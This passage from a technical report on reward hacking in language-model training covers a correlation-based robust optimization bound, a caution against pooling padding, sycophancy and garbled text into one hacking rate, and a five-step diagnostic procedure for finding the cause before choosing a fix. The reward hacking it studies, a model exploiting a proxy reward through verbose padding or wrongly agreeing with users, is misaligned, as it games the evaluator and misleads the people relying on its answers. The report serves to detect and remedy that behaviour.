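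The hypothesis explains why almost any proxy has exploitable errors, but it doesn't predict that one remedy will fix them all. Wang and colleagues themselves group remedies by the part of the process they act on, such as richer evaluation to counter compression and limits on optimization to counter amplification. They also distinguish four levels of exploitation: surface features of a response, its reasoning, the evaluator, and the surrounding environment.

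They place verbosity and sycophancy together at the first level, whereas this report usually separates them. Fein and colleagues' correction method worked for length but not cleanly for agreement, which supports the separation.

#### One guarantee for every error with the same correlation

*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* gives a more mathematical argument that overoptimization is one failure. Its method assumes that developers know only the correlation ρ between the proxy and the true reward on the reference policy's behavior, and trains the policy to do as well as possible under the worst true reward consistent with that correlation.

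Measure both rewards in standard deviations under the reference policy, and let g be the policy's gain in average proxy reward. If the policy never does anything the reference policy never does, then

gain in true reward ≥ ρg − √(1 − ρ²) × √(χ² − g²)

where χ² is the policy's χ² divergence from the reference policy. The smallest divergence that can produce a proxy gain of g is g² itself. With ρ = 0.8 and g = 0.5, a policy that moves this efficiently gains at least 0.4 in true reward. One that reaches the same proxy gain with a divergence of 1.25 could lose up to 0.2.

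At the smallest divergence, each response's relative probability rises linearly with its proxy reward, as in the χ² method when it removes no responses. The gain in true reward is then exactly ρg, whether the proxy is noisy or ranks two modes in the wrong order. Only the correlation matters for limited optimization of this kind, not the cause of the error. This is the strongest mathematical support for a single treatment.

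The researchers tested the method on five tasks, including a language task with a 70-million-parameter model as the proxy reward and an 8-billion-parameter model as the true reward. The method achieved better worst-case results than the earlier regularization method of Laidlaw and colleagues. On the language task, an ensemble of reward models improved true reward only slightly. The researchers had no principled way to choose ρ, so they tried several values and kept the one with the best worst-case result. The chosen values ranged from 0.3 to 0.9 across tasks.

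Even this approach has to treat unfamiliar behavior as a separate case. The researchers left trajectories out of the worst-case results when the trained policy reached situations that the reference policy never did, and they separately reported how often this happened.

A limit designed to protect against every possible error doesn't use information about the actual one. In the earlier two-mode example, the best limit on optimization gained 0.10 in true reward, while equalizing the modes' average scores gained 1.00. A general limit makes sense when a developer doesn't know the cause, but finding and fixing the cause can raise true reward much more.

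#### Why one rate can hide a successful fix

*EvalSafetyGap* cautions that distinct mechanisms of reward hacking "should not be pooled into one rate". Suppose 60 of 1,000 responses are padded, 30 wrongly agree with the user and 10 are strange text. A length penalty then halves the padding but doubles the wrongful agreement. The total is still 100, so the combined rate doesn't change even though padding fell and wrongful agreement rose.

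The warning is compatible with Wang and colleagues' explanation. All three failures may arise because evaluators compress human aims, but counting the failures doesn't show which mechanism to fix. EvalSafetyGap applies the same caution to the variants of Goodhart's law, requiring evidence of the mechanism itself before a study attributes a failure to one variant.

### A diagnostic procedure

The following procedure is for finding the cause before choosing a fix. Experiments support some of its steps, while others rest on mathematics or are proposals.

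1. **Label the kinds of answer.** Before optimizing, decide which kinds matter and label a sample of the reference policy's responses to each prompt. Luo and colleagues showed that this can work for robots, where the scores of labeled failures predicted which ones would grow. For language models, Shapira and colleagues predicted the direction of a shift toward agreement but not its size.

2. **Compute both covariance terms.** Obtain a trusted measure of true reward for the sample, then calculate the within-mode and between-mode terms for each prompt. Repeat the calculation with responses weighted as they would be at higher λ. A negative between-mode term points to wrong mode selection, and a within-mode term that shrinks or turns negative points to within-mode exploitation. The identity behind this step has a proof, but its use for choosing a fix rests on worked examples.

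3. **Measure error against unfamiliarity.** Check whether the proxy overrates unfamiliar responses more than familiar ones, comparing responses from the same checkpoint with similar proxy rewards. Dai and colleagues' results support looking for this pattern, although their comparison lacked that control. Wahi notes that estimating how error grows with distance for a real evaluator is a separate empirical task, and gives a counterexample in which the policies closer to the reference allow the larger proxy error.

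4. **Relabel fresh outputs.** Optimize briefly, by best-of-n or a short training run, and collect new judgments on the results. Lamparth and colleagues' theorems support testing on these outputs, and Wolf and colleagues found that retraining on fresh comparisons helped. Have the original annotators label one copy of the sample and people who check the facts label another. If only the fact-checkers' labels repair the reward model, the problem was probably in the original labels and not in its extrapolation. This comparison is a proposal, not something that either study tested.

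5. **Change one thing at a time.** Apply the fix that matches the evidence, then repeat all the measurements, including those for the failures it was not meant to affect. EvalSafetyGap recommends that studies state what they change, what they hold fixed and what they cannot observe. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy after any correction.

The last step is hard because a correction often changes the scale of the reward. A correction that halves the spread of the scores has the same effect as halving λ, so true reward may improve only because the policy moved less. Developers should therefore report the spread before and after the correction, and compare the policies at the same KL divergence as well as at the same penalty.

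Lamparth and colleagues also suggest trying the correction at several strengths. If a partial correction raises true reward and the full one lowers it, the full correction is too strong. If every strength lowers true reward, the correction is probably removing useful information. For example, longer answers sometimes contain needed detail, and a length penalty can't separate that detail from padding at any strength.

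A single training run is not enough to judge a fix. In *Steering RL Training*, runs with the same settings often ended with either almost no exploitation or a lot of it, so one run could have made the same fix look like a success or a failure. Lamparth and colleagues also recommend testing a fix with at least two different reference policies, because it can succeed with one and cause substitution with another, even when the reward model is the same.
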